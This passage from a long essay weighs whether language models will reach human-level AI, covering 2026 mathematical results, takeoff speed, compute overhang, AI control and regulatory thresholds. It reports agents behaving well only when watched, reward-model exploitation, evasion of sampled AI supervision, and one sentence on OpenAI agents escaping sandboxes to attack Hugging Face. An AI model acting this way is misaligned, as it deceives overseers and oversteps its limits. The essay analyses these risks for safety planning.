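That 20% is well below the ten-year probability from Lindy's law, which is 53% for a step like the transformer and 38% for one like deep learning. The law gives 20% only if the last comparable advance came 40 years ago. Still, a 20% chance of human-level AI within ten years would once have seemed extreme, as Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). She recalls that in 2016 an author spent 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By 2025, both industry leaders and traditional sceptics were giving dates between 3 and 20 years away.

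Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites a forecast at the late end of that range from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. LeCun's hoped-for date, the mid-2030s, is near the middle of the range.

Toner's observation is about what people believe, and the objection to Byrnes also applies to it. Many forecasters moved their dates earlier because language models turned out better than they expected. If the doubt is correct, part of that success is irrelevant to their forecasts, and they should move their dates somewhat later. They shouldn't return all the way to their 2016 dates, because the money, chips and researchers that language models attracted would still be there.

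### The evidence of late 2026

All these estimates assume that the doubt is correct, but the events of 2026 have made it harder to hold. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, language models had not settled even a moderately famous open problem until six months earlier. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that AI might help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, noted that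 forecasters still expected it in 2035 a week before the announcement.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the proof amazing but denies that human-level AI has arrived. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who guided Claude for months, and Marcus thinks Claude couldn't have found the proof alone. Marcus also complains that the proof is 250,000 pages long, but that figure was Alpöge's joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at about 60,000 pages. Marcus is right about how much Alpöge contributed, but the doubt is about what language models will ever be able to do, and their contribution had grown very quickly.

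The proof also made one of Byrnes's examples out of date. People had told him that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it by now. He answered that nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite the offer of a million dollars and eternal fame. To an imagined critic who said that billions of dollars of effort would surely have solved it, he replied, "I dunno! Maybe! But not necessarily." His general point still holds, since a discovery of enormous value did stay out of reach for 167 years. But the example now also suggests that problems people failed to solve for generations can be solved quickly once AI is used on them, and designing a better AI may be one of those problems.

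LeCun had answered this before the proof appeared. In Seoul on 12 October, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that language models excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most information in the real world is far harder to predict than language. As before, his evidence was that nobody has built a fully self-driving car or a robot that can do a task without training. But "predictable" does not seem to describe a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859. A better version of his reply is that a model can practise on millions of problems in mathematics and programming and learn from every success, because a computer can check a proof or a program in a way that nobody can check a plan for running a household. Williams takes this possibility seriously, and imagines a world in which AI solves the hardest problems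 in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

Ten days after the proof, IT之家 reported LeCun's view again and compared it with a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Zahavy argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius, and that an AI should develop physical intuition in simulated worlds before it derives formulas. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis should test this view. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Mathematicians have only begun to read Alpöge's proof, so nobody knows yet whether it contains either.

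None of this refutes the strongest claim, because Byrnes and LeCun both allow that language models may excel at some things and never learn others. But people who expected language models to reach human level had more reason to predict these proofs than people who doubted it. The proofs should therefore move some probability back to p₁, the chance that a language model reaches human level first, but only a modest amount, because skill at mathematics is weak evidence about work in the physical world. The proofs are weaker evidence against the claim about today's recipe, because the recipe kept changing as the models improved.

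### Whether language models will find their successor

LeCun's concession about code and mathematics weakens the case for a long delay. Researchers write down a new architecture as equations, program it and run tests on it. If language models are good at code and mathematics, they are good at much of the work of developing their replacements. Yudkowsky similarly thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI".

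Williams more cautiously suggests that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be a sign of faster progress in the coming months, because proving it seems similar to the mathematical optimization that makes AI models more capable. Williams adds that nobody knows for sure.

Byrnes expects much less. In *Foom & Doom 1* he grants that language models will probably help people find the next paradigm, but puts them in the same category as earlier research tools such as Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. He adds that he wouldn't much care if he were wrong about this, because the danger he worries about comes from the new kind of AI, whoever or whatever discovers it. The size of the danger may not depend on how much language models help, but its date depends on it a great deal. Tools can also have large effects. Even if Claude couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis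 alone, as Marcus thinks, its work with Alpöge produced a proof that Tao had tentatively placed in 2050.

If AI doubled the pace of the whole search from now on, the median wait for a step as large as the transformer would fall from 9 years to 4.5. If it doubled the pace of only half of the work, research would go about a third faster and the median wait would be close to 7 years. The smaller effect seems more likely, because language models do best on tasks whose results a computer can check, and looking for an architecture nobody has thought of is hardly that kind of task.

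Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, lists 14 common mistakes about dates for human-level AI in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. One is to assume that AI research is just hill-climbing, in which researchers make a small change, measure the result and keep whatever helps. Language models can do this very fast. If small improvements to current designs can lead to the successor to language models, as Greenblatt's picture of gradual combination suggests, language models could make it arrive much sooner. If the successor requires a different approach, its first versions will probably score worse than today's models, and an automated search that keeps only improvements would discard them. Somebody would have to persist with a design that looked inferior, and faster testing alone would not show them which one.

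## What a delay is worth

If language models fail and human-level AI comes years later, people get extra time to prepare for it. Even Byrnes, who thinks the later design will be more dangerous, writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that it would be better, other things equal, for human-level AI to come later, because alignment researchers are making progress but are "nowhere near ready".

Some of the work can start at once. Byrnes expects the successor to learn much as the brain does, so he studies how the brain gives people compassion and a wish to follow norms, hoping that engineers can build something similar into a machine. Governments could use the delay to write rules, as scientists once did for genetic engineering. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, for fear of biological accidents. A year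 later the Asilomar Conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines. According to the AI Impacts essay *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), the rules are still stricter than before the halt.

Those scientists paused deliberately so that they could write rules. A delay caused by the failure of language models would be unplanned, and it might lead people to prepare less. Byrnes complains that many people believe either that language models will reach human level within a couple of years or that human-level AI is all hype. If the models failed, those people would decide it was hype, and funding for safety research could disappear along with other AI funding. AI Impacts expects something similar after a ban on AI, with investors leaving quickly and students choosing other careers. Byrnes argues that people routinely plan 25 years ahead for climate change and retirement,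 so they could do the same for AI. They could, but they would have to do it just after AI had disappointed them.

### Correcting faults, as with aircraft

LeCun's hopes depend more on what happens after the delay than on the delay itself. He told the 2025 summit that human-level AI is "not going to be an event". According to the transcript in Digital Watch, he expects engineers to build something at the level of a rat or a cat first, which will give them "some time to figure out how to make those systems safe".

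*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes LeCun as saying that worrying about aligning superhuman AI today is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects AI to become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did. He says mistakes may hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity". At the summit, he said an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next airliner is to blow up.

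That last figure describes a mature technology. As LeCun himself says, flying is safe because engineers have worked on it for decades, and they learned a lot from crashes. This method works as long as people survive each failure and can find out what went wrong. One possible failure of human-level AI is a permanent loss of human control, after which nobody could build an improved version. So the comparison helps LeCun only if smaller failures of the same kind come first. A machine with a cat's abilities could reveal some faults, such as a badly written objective that makes a robot break things. It probably couldn't reveal a fault that requires more intelligence than a cat has, such as behaving well only while people are watching.

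Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed LeCun at the summit, objected that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also has to pass tests and get official approval, and that chatbots escape such rules because the risk of major harm from them is small. This is a fair answer for products, but it doesn't cover an AI that becomes dangerous during development, before its developers seek approval to sell it. For example, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be inside sandboxes when they attacked Hugging Face.

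Like LeCun, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI trusts ordinary engineering. He wrote in 2021 that the field would succeed if it adopted the safety practices common in other professions. Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), and began by remarking that hardly anyone in alignment calls for a written specification, which is where an engineer would start. A reader of the essay pointed out that AI companies do write one for their chatbots, covering how a model should respond to requests for a bioweapon or medical advice, for example. So language model developers have adopted some of the practices Achiam recommended, but a document in English is much less useful for an agent whose aims come from a formula.

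LeCun has also said that until somebody has a "semi credible design" for human-level AI, people who debate its safety are "discussing the sex of angels". If he is right, almost the only years useful for safety work are those between a credible design and a dangerous system. Byrnes, by contrast, expects so few of those years that people must do most of the work before the design appears.

### Whether safety work on language models carries over

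Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. If they are wrong, the value of the delay depends on how much of their work applies to other architectures.

Greenblatt thinks much of the safety work on language models would transfer to later architectures. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he names three methods that he expects to transfer "straightforwardly": training on human feedback, interpretability (working out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity) and control (limiting the harm that an AI could do even if it were misaligned). He and Byrnes argue about MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019 that plans with a learned model of the game. Greenblatt accepts that such a system can differ greatly from a language model in ways that matter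 for alignment, but he points out that both are products of machine learning.

Byrnes disagrees most sharply about human feedback. Training on human feedback only selects among kinds of reply the model can already produce, often with a penalty if the model drifts too far from its original state. If developers push this training harder, the model finds odd outputs that the automatic rater happens to score highly, such as the word "bean" repeated many times. This failure is a nuisance but isn't dangerous, because it makes the model less capable.

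Byrnes envisions a successor to language models that gets all its behaviour from reinforcement learning. Light training would leave it unable to do anything, so developers would have to train it heavily, and he expects this to produce a capable agent with strange goals. Developers also can't use ratings of behaviour to distinguish an agent that avoids doing bad things from one that avoids getting caught.

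This argument fits LeCun's design only in part, because his agent would learn about the world by prediction and use a cost function to choose its actions. LeCun said at the summit that the safe system he has in mind "will be very different in the design from current LLMs", which in his view have no real objectives. According to 박, he told reporters in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. If he is right about the difference in design, success at this fine-tuning is weak evidence about the system he is building.

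Byrnes is equally doubtful about using AI to supervise AI. The usual plan is for a weaker, trusted system to check a small sample of a stronger system's decisions. His example is a strong AI that has spent six months planning a new company. Each decision depends on everything it has learned about the business, so a supervisor that sees one decision in a thousand can't tell whether it is a good one. Checking that sample properly would take almost as much work as repeating the whole project. If the supervisor did learn everything the strong AI had learned, its own motives might change, and people would have less reason to trust it.

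Testing has the same difficulty. A language model's parameters stay fixed after release, so people use the same model that companies tested. But an agent that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out a week later.

Byrnes's objections don't apply to everything on Greenblatt's list. Interpretability tools should carry over to a new architecture if it is still a neural network, although researchers would have to work out again what its internal numbers mean. Containment probably carries over best. LeCun told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If so, a few years spent on better sandboxes would help with any architecture, and Byrnes also wants test procedures of this kind ready in advance. The methods most closely tied to how language models learn, especially human feedback, seem least likely to carry over.

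### Compute overhang

Companies have filled huge data centres with chips to train and run language models. If somebody then discovers a better algorithm, it could use those chips at once. Computing power that is already available to a new algorithm is called a compute overhang, or hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* explains that with an overhang, as soon as one powerful AI system exists, many probably will, because there is already enough hardware to run many copies.

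The overhang could be large. Byrnes cites Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and he guesses that the successor could reach human level with a thousandth of that. Chips also improve during a delay. The estimate from the discussion below *Foom & Doom 1* implies that computing costs will fall by about 32% a year between 2025 and 2030. If they kept falling at that rate through an eight-year delay, the same money would buy about 20 times as much computation by the end.

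An overhang matters more if Greenblatt is right about the successor than if Byrnes is. Greenblatt expects early versions to be very inefficient, and thinks they might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts. A shortage of chips would then slow progress and give people time to react, but Greenblatt acknowledges that idle data centres would remove this constraint. Byrnes thinks a single gaming card might be enough, so he never expected a shortage to slow progress much. In his view, spare chips mainly affect how many copies could soon exist.

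AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies by examining several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries and from 21 of its own case studies. An overhang should appear as steady progress, then a pause with an outside cause, then a burst of catching up thanks to better inputs. AI Impacts found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the war. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. The record rose very fast for two years, didn't quite reach the old trend and then stalled again. A follow-up comment on the essay's LessWrong page adds the US navy between the world wars as a possible partial case, but the navies of the other great powers showed nothing similar.

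These findings are less reassuring about LeCun's scenario than they first appear, because the essay is about government bans and leaves out pauses caused by the difficulty of the technology itself. The failure of language models would be a pause of that second kind, and the essay does describe two of those. Progress in optical fibre slowed because the fourth generation of cables needed three changes at once, then sped up after engineers made them until it caught up with the earlier trend. Particle accelerators improved slowly as old designs reached their limits, then quickly when physicists found new ones. In both cases progress sped up because of the new design rather than a stockpile of some input, so they are precedents for a sudden recovery but not for an overhang.

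One of AI Impacts' suggested reasons why overhangs are rare applies here. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for some more specialized ones. If language models disappointed their backers, companies would buy fewer chips, and manufacturers would have less reason to improve them. The chips already in data centres would remain, but they would age. A reader of AI Impacts' blog argued, however, that progress in other technologies was limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. LeCun would say that research limits AI too. But if AI needs a new idea, the chips will already be there when somebody has it. The overhang would probably be considerable if the successor came within a few years of the language models' failure, and smaller if it took decades.

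### How sharp the takeoff would be

Takeoff is the transition from AI with little general ability to AI far beyond human ability. LeCun's plan to correct faults as they appear requires a gradual takeoff. Byrnes expects a sharp one, because he thinks the successor to language models won't learn by imitation.

Language models get most of their ability by imitating what people write. This made them useful early, but it is unclear how to take them far beyond what people already know. A system that doesn't imitate has to work everything out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. For most of its development it will be worse than a language model at nearly everything people want from AI, so few people will pay attention to it. Byrnes can't think of anything that would let such a system do useful intellectual work but keep it from surpassing people. He thinks its developers will have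 solved nearly all the hard problems by the time it can do something impressive that language models can't.

Byrnes guesses that taking a system from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence will require between 0 and 30 person-years of research, over 0 to 2 calendar years. He says the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence. At the low end of his range, a single training run could be enough, and the system could reach superintelligence before its developers had released anything. A group with a long lead over its rivals could slow down deliberately, but Byrnes expects this to gain months at best.

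Byrnes could accept LeCun's view that AI will reach the level of rats and cats before that of humans. Engineers might spend many years refining and even selling a robot with a cat's abilities, and then have less than two years in which AI passes through every higher level. Better language models would make the problem worse by raising the standard that their successor has to meet, which is already much higher than when Byrnes wrote in June 2025.

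Greenblatt's main reply is that weaker versions will come first. He expects that somebody will train a system that can automate big parts of AI research, using a much larger cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also mix imitation into the new design to get useful results sooner. Byrnes thinks this would hold the system back, just as a person who automatically repeated whatever others said, instead of asking what they meant, would learn less.

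Both men cite programs that play the board game Go. At the start of its 15th hour of training, one version of AlphaGo Zero played at about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player, and by the 40th hour it was somewhat better than the best. Go programs in general took many years to get through the human range, even though this run looks like a sharp takeoff. Greenblatt warns that progress within a single training run can look misleadingly fast.

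Greenblatt prefers to ask how much extra computation each improvement requires, and he measures skill in standard deviations of human players' ability. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. AlphaZero gained roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation, so it would need about 30 to 300 times as much to get from the first level to the second. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects a gain of only about 1.2 per tenfold increase when systems are matching top humans. If that rate held throughout, the same improvement would require nearly 40,000 times as much computation. Building that many new chips would take a long time, but companies with idle data centres could make part of the improvement quickly. An overhang would therefore make takeoff sharper even on Greenblatt's account.

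Another commenter argued that evolution keeps a change only if it is immediately useful. The human brain must therefore have developed through many separate improvements, perhaps 20, the commenter reasoned, and a machine with only some of them should already be valuable. Byrnes replied that a machine missing any essential part would do nothing impressive that language models can't already do. A third commenter compared the problem to copying a steam engine piece by piece. The engine developed from simpler working engines, but the copy may not run until the last piece is in place.

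Byrnes says his figures are guesses, and the history of technology supports Greenblatt's view. AI Impacts found that sudden jumps are uncommon, and that they more often follow a period of accelerating progress than a pause. But this isn't enough to support LeCun's argument, because engineers took decades to make aircraft safe, and a takeoff several times slower than Byrnes expects could still be over within ten years.

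### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if people built it today, and that each year of safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk. If the later design is just as dangerous to begin with, an eight-year delay lowers the risk to 20% × 0.95⁸, or about 13%.

If only a quarter of the work applies to the new design, each year removes 1.25% of the remaining risk instead of 5%, and after eight years the risk is still 18%. If a compute overhang then raises the risk by a fifth, it reaches about 22%, higher than at the start. The table gives results for other shares.

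| Share of safety work that carries over | Risk after eight years, no overhang | Risk after eight years, overhang adds a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13% | 16% |
| Half | 16% | 20% |
| A quarter | 18% | 22% |
| None | 20% | 24% |

Without the overhang, the delay lowers the risk if any of the work carries over, but with the overhang, more than about 45% of it must carry over.

A gradual takeoff would improve these results. Suppose a quarter of the work carries over at first, but weak versions of the successor appear five years into the delay. Researchers can then test their methods on the successor's design, so all their work in the last three years counts. The risk falls to 16% without an overhang and 19% with one. Work in those three years removes about 14% of the risk remaining when they begin, while work in the first five removes only 6%.

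## Who would build the later system

Extra years of safety work help only if whoever builds the later system uses the results. In late 2026 the possible builders include Google, a small company in Paris and a secretive one in California. If Byrnes is right about how little computing power the system will need, there could eventually be thousands more.

### Companies betting on other designs

On its website, AMI Labs names seven founders: LeCun, Alex LeBrun, Laurent Solly, Mike Rabbat, Min Lin, Pascale Fung and Saining Xie. LeBrun runs the company day to day. He co-founded Nabla, a health AI company, and once worked under LeCun at Meta, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

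AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) puts its valuation at $3.5 billion before the investment. Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment office led the round, and Nvidia and Samsung also invested.

AMI Labs wants to build systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan, and that are "controllable and safe". It hopes to sell them for use in industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. One possible use is finding ways to improve aircraft part designs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026). In the long run, AMI wants a single general-purpose world model that can automate tasks across many industries.

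None of this was on sale by late November 2026. FutureSearch's *When will AMI Labs first make a product* (2026) collects AMI's conflicting statements about timing. In January LeBrun expected something usable in a product within about a year, in April there was talk of five years, and in October LeCun said "soon". So far AMI's researchers have published papers and code, and the company has signed non-binding agreements with G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi.

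AMI says little in public about safety. It says its agents will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails", but doesn't explain on its front page what these will forbid or who will check them. For a machine that runs a chemical plant, safety mostly means not damaging the plant or hurting the staff, and customers would insist on that. They would have less reason to ask whether a much more capable successor would resist being switched off.

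Three other companies led by famous researchers have raised at least as much money. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and promised to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, the company has about 50 staff and has not published any papers. Nvidia invested in it in July 2026, and Reuters put the amount at $5 billion. Nvidia's announcement, quoted in Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026), mentions "a new research direction" without specifying it, so the company could still be working on a kind of language model.

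David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe its goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, without pre-training or imitation. Silver's agent would learn by trial and error, whereas LeCun's would learn largely by observing the world. Ineffable's plan is therefore closer than AMI's to the system Byrnes fears, which gets all its behaviour from reinforcement learning.

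Fei-Fei Li's San Francisco company, World Labs, sells Marble, which generates three-dimensional scenes from text and images. Li calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI, and Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) summarizes the three meanings she gives it. Renderers produce convincing images, simulators reproduce the physical structure of a world, and planners predict what a robot or other agent should do. Only planners choose actions, so a company can build excellent world models without coming much closer to the agent LeCun describes. Li considers renderers the most commercially viable today, but writes that the whole industry is racing to build a robot that can plan.

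FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts how much computing power several of these companies will have, measured by the electricity it uses.

| Company | Stated route | Money raised | Forecast computing power, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models that predict abstract summaries | about $1 billion | 0.028 gigawatts |
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | about $8 billion | 0.29 gigawatts |
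| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | $1.1 billion | 0.16 gigawatts |
| World Labs | Generated three-dimensional worlds | over $1 billion | no forecast |

These are median forecasts with very wide ranges (AMI's runs from 0.003 to 0.21 gigawatts). OpenAI is building towards ten gigawatts, about 350 times AMI's median forecast.

FutureSearch, which helped produce the dates in *AI 2027*, expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the new companies has anything serious. It concludes that investors in the new companies are betting against superintelligence. But Sutskever and Silver are both trying to build superintelligence, so their investors may only be betting that today's leading companies won't build it first.

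### Specialists, giants and small groups

If one of these specialists succeeds, governments will know which company it is and where it is based, but they may not know much else. A regulator who waited for Safe Superintelligence to release a product might see nothing until the system was finished, although Sutskever said in a 2026 interview that even his plan would involve gradual release. AMI intends to publish its research and some of its code, in keeping with LeCun's long support for open models. Outside researchers could then look for faults, but competitors could also copy the design. The British government owns part of Ineffable through its Sovereign AI fund, so it has a financial interest in a company it may have to restrain.

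One reason to think a large company will build the later system, even if a specialist invents it, is that companies copy each other's methods. Google researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. Scott Alexander expects the big laboratories to take up a successor if language models stop improving. Shimel (2026), in *From Words to Worlds*, lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Meta among the companies already building world models, one candidate successor. LeBrun has described world models as complementary to language models, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. If he is right, the companies with the best language models have a head start on a system that combines the two.

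A large AI company would be the easiest builder to oversee, because governments already watch these companies and they have safety staff, test procedures and a great deal to lose. The drawback is that a company with a compute overhang could train a promising prototype on a vast scale within months.

A specialist could also need a much larger company's help. AMI had no contract for computing power in late November, and Safe Superintelligence is relying on Nvidia's newest chips to increase its computing power tenfold. Nvidia has invested in both companies and in Ineffable. It has also invested in the world-model company Odyssey, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). A government could learn a lot from the specialists' chip supplier about which of them were about to train a large system.

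In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes thinks it would be only marginally helpful for governments to know where all the giant data centres are and what code they are running. He predicts that once somebody has found and developed the new design, probably tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He estimates that training would take about 2 × 10²² operations. A gaming card that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need six years for that, but 300 such cards would need eight days, and many university departments could afford them.

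His prediction is about what happens after the discovery, which someone still has to make. If takeoff is as sharp as he expects, the first group might finish before most of the others had started. The others would matter mainly if the first group tried to be careful, because it could not pause for long without being overtaken. An agreement among the five biggest companies would not cover the other groups.

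Who would build the later system depends heavily on how much computing power it needs, and Byrnes bases his estimate largely on his own views about which computations the brain performs. If Greenblatt is right that early versions will be very inefficient, only a company with huge data centres could build one, whoever had the idea. Specialists seem most likely to build it first if it needs more computing power than a university has but less than a giant company has, and if they keep the design secret.

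### What the computing thresholds catch

Several laws use training computation to identify models that might be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same figure.

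Estimates of what human-level AI will require fall on both sides of these lines.

| System | Training operations | Above the EU threshold? | Above California's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate for the successor | 2 × 10²² | No | No |
| One human lifetime of learning | 3 × 10²³ | No | No |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Greenblatt's inefficient early version | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

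If Byrnes is right, the successor could be trained with about 2 × 10²² operations, which is 500 times below the EU's threshold and 5,000 times below California's. Lawmakers could lower the thresholds that far, but they would then also cover GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, and many harmless models since.

AMI could cross the present thresholds, but not easily. FutureSearch forecasts that it will have 0.028 gigawatts in 2028, enough to run 20,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would reach the EU's threshold in about two weeks and California's in about five months. Newer chips would be faster, but a company with that little computing power is unlikely to use all of it on a single model for five months.

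Some builders could escape the Act's rules for general-purpose models for reasons other than model size. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. JEPA generates none of these. The Commission could still argue that a JEPA model capable of many different tasks meets the Act's broader definition. It can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if the model is capable enough, but it has to find out about the model first.

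In California, the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion but sells nothing, so it would be exempt from those duties however large its model was. The revenue test spares start-ups paperwork, which is reasonable when a company's revenue roughly tracks how powerful its models are, but it works poorly for a company that plans to earn nothing until it has built a superintelligence.

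The AI Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. If takeoff came before release, as Byrnes thinks possible, the law would apply too late.

Computation remains a useful measure because a developer knows it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. The thresholds should cover a large company that uses LeCun's idea in large-scale training. They may cover a specialist, but they would miss nearly all of Byrnes's small groups.

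### Campaigns and pauses

Byrnes thinks some attempts to slow AI down could help the research that worries him most. He thinks progress toward human-level AI depends mainly on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. Most public campaigns against AI are about language models, so these researchers can join in. He imagines them telling campaigners "I don't like LLMs either!" and concluding that they are all on the same team.

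He says nearly everyone he can think of who does this kind of research already describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" and even "interpretability". He believes they are mostly sincere but mistaken, and that they will convince friends, colleagues and regulators as they have convinced themselves.

AMI Labs appeared several months after Byrnes wrote this, and its promise of "controllable and safe" systems fits his description. Cathay Capital, one of its investors, also mentions an "emphasis on safety and reliability" in its announcement, *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution*. But this language could just reflect what hospitals and factories want to buy. Byrnes gives examples of researchers who use it, but none of a campaign that ended up supporting them. LeCun is hardly seeking the campaigners' support either. Constantin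 reports that he calls effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, "super toxic". Governments and investors seem more likely than campaigners to be persuaded by the promise of a safer alternative to chatbots.

Byrnes also worries that a pause could backfire. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, called for a halt to giant AI experiments. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes judged that a pause in training unprecedentedly large models would probably be good if transformative AI turns out to be a language model, but "probably counterproductive" if it turns out to be something very different. Developers can improve AI by training larger models or by finding better algorithms, and he guesses that doing less of one leads to more of the other. If a law banned the largest training runs, for example, a laboratory could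 use the same chips for thousands of small experiments and move its staff to new designs. Someone who thinks only a new design can reach human level would expect such a ban to speed up the dangerous work while stopping only harmless training runs.

Supporters of a pause can reply that the leading laboratories are also searching for new designs, with more resources than anyone else. FutureSearch describes the new companies' money, computing power and staff as a tiny fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic have. Anything that slows the leaders in general should therefore also slow the search for a successor. It would also hold back the language models that might help with that search.

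Both arguments can be right, because they concern different policies. Suppose the leading laboratories do 70% of the world's search for new designs. If a ban on large training runs makes them search 20% faster, the whole search speeds up by 14%. If a broader slowdown, such as a limit on their total chips and spending, halves their search instead, the whole search slows by 35%. Everyone else would have to more than double their efforts to make up for it.

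If a slowdown made work on language models less attractive, somewhat more researchers might move to other kinds of AI. Louis Castricato had studied language models for eight years when he began to feel that he had reached a dead end, according to Fortune. He left his doctorate at Brown University and founded Overworld, which builds interactive worlds for video games. If useful experiments need only a few cheap chips, as Byrnes believes, a limit on chips would not hold such researchers back much.

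Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate small experiments that he calls discussing it a waste of time. He would rather persuade researchers not to share ideas that could lead to transformative AI, and persuade their managers to stop rewarding open publication. He points out that companies in most other industries publish far less than AI companies do. He expects this persuasion to gain a little time at best. AI researchers have strong reasons to refuse, since their careers depend on publishing and it helps others check their work. On its website, AMI Labs invites academics to build the future of AI with it through open publications and open source.

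## How a world-model agent chooses its actions

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes the basic design that AMI Labs is developing, in which an agent predicts the results of its possible actions and carries out the ones with the best results. LeCun calls it a position paper and says that almost all of its ideas are older. Control engineers have used predictive models since the 1950s, in a method they call model-predictive control. They usually write the model themselves, but LeCun's agent would learn it, along with part of its cost function, the formula that measures how bad a state is.

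### The parts of the agent

Suppose the agent is a robot that fetches coffee. Its perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers called the state, s. The state describes what matters for the task, such as where the robot, the cup and any people are. The world model takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state. It also fills in what the sensors miss, such as a table leg hidden behind a chair.

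The cost module turns each state into a single number. LeCun compares this number to discomfort, so lower is better. It has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

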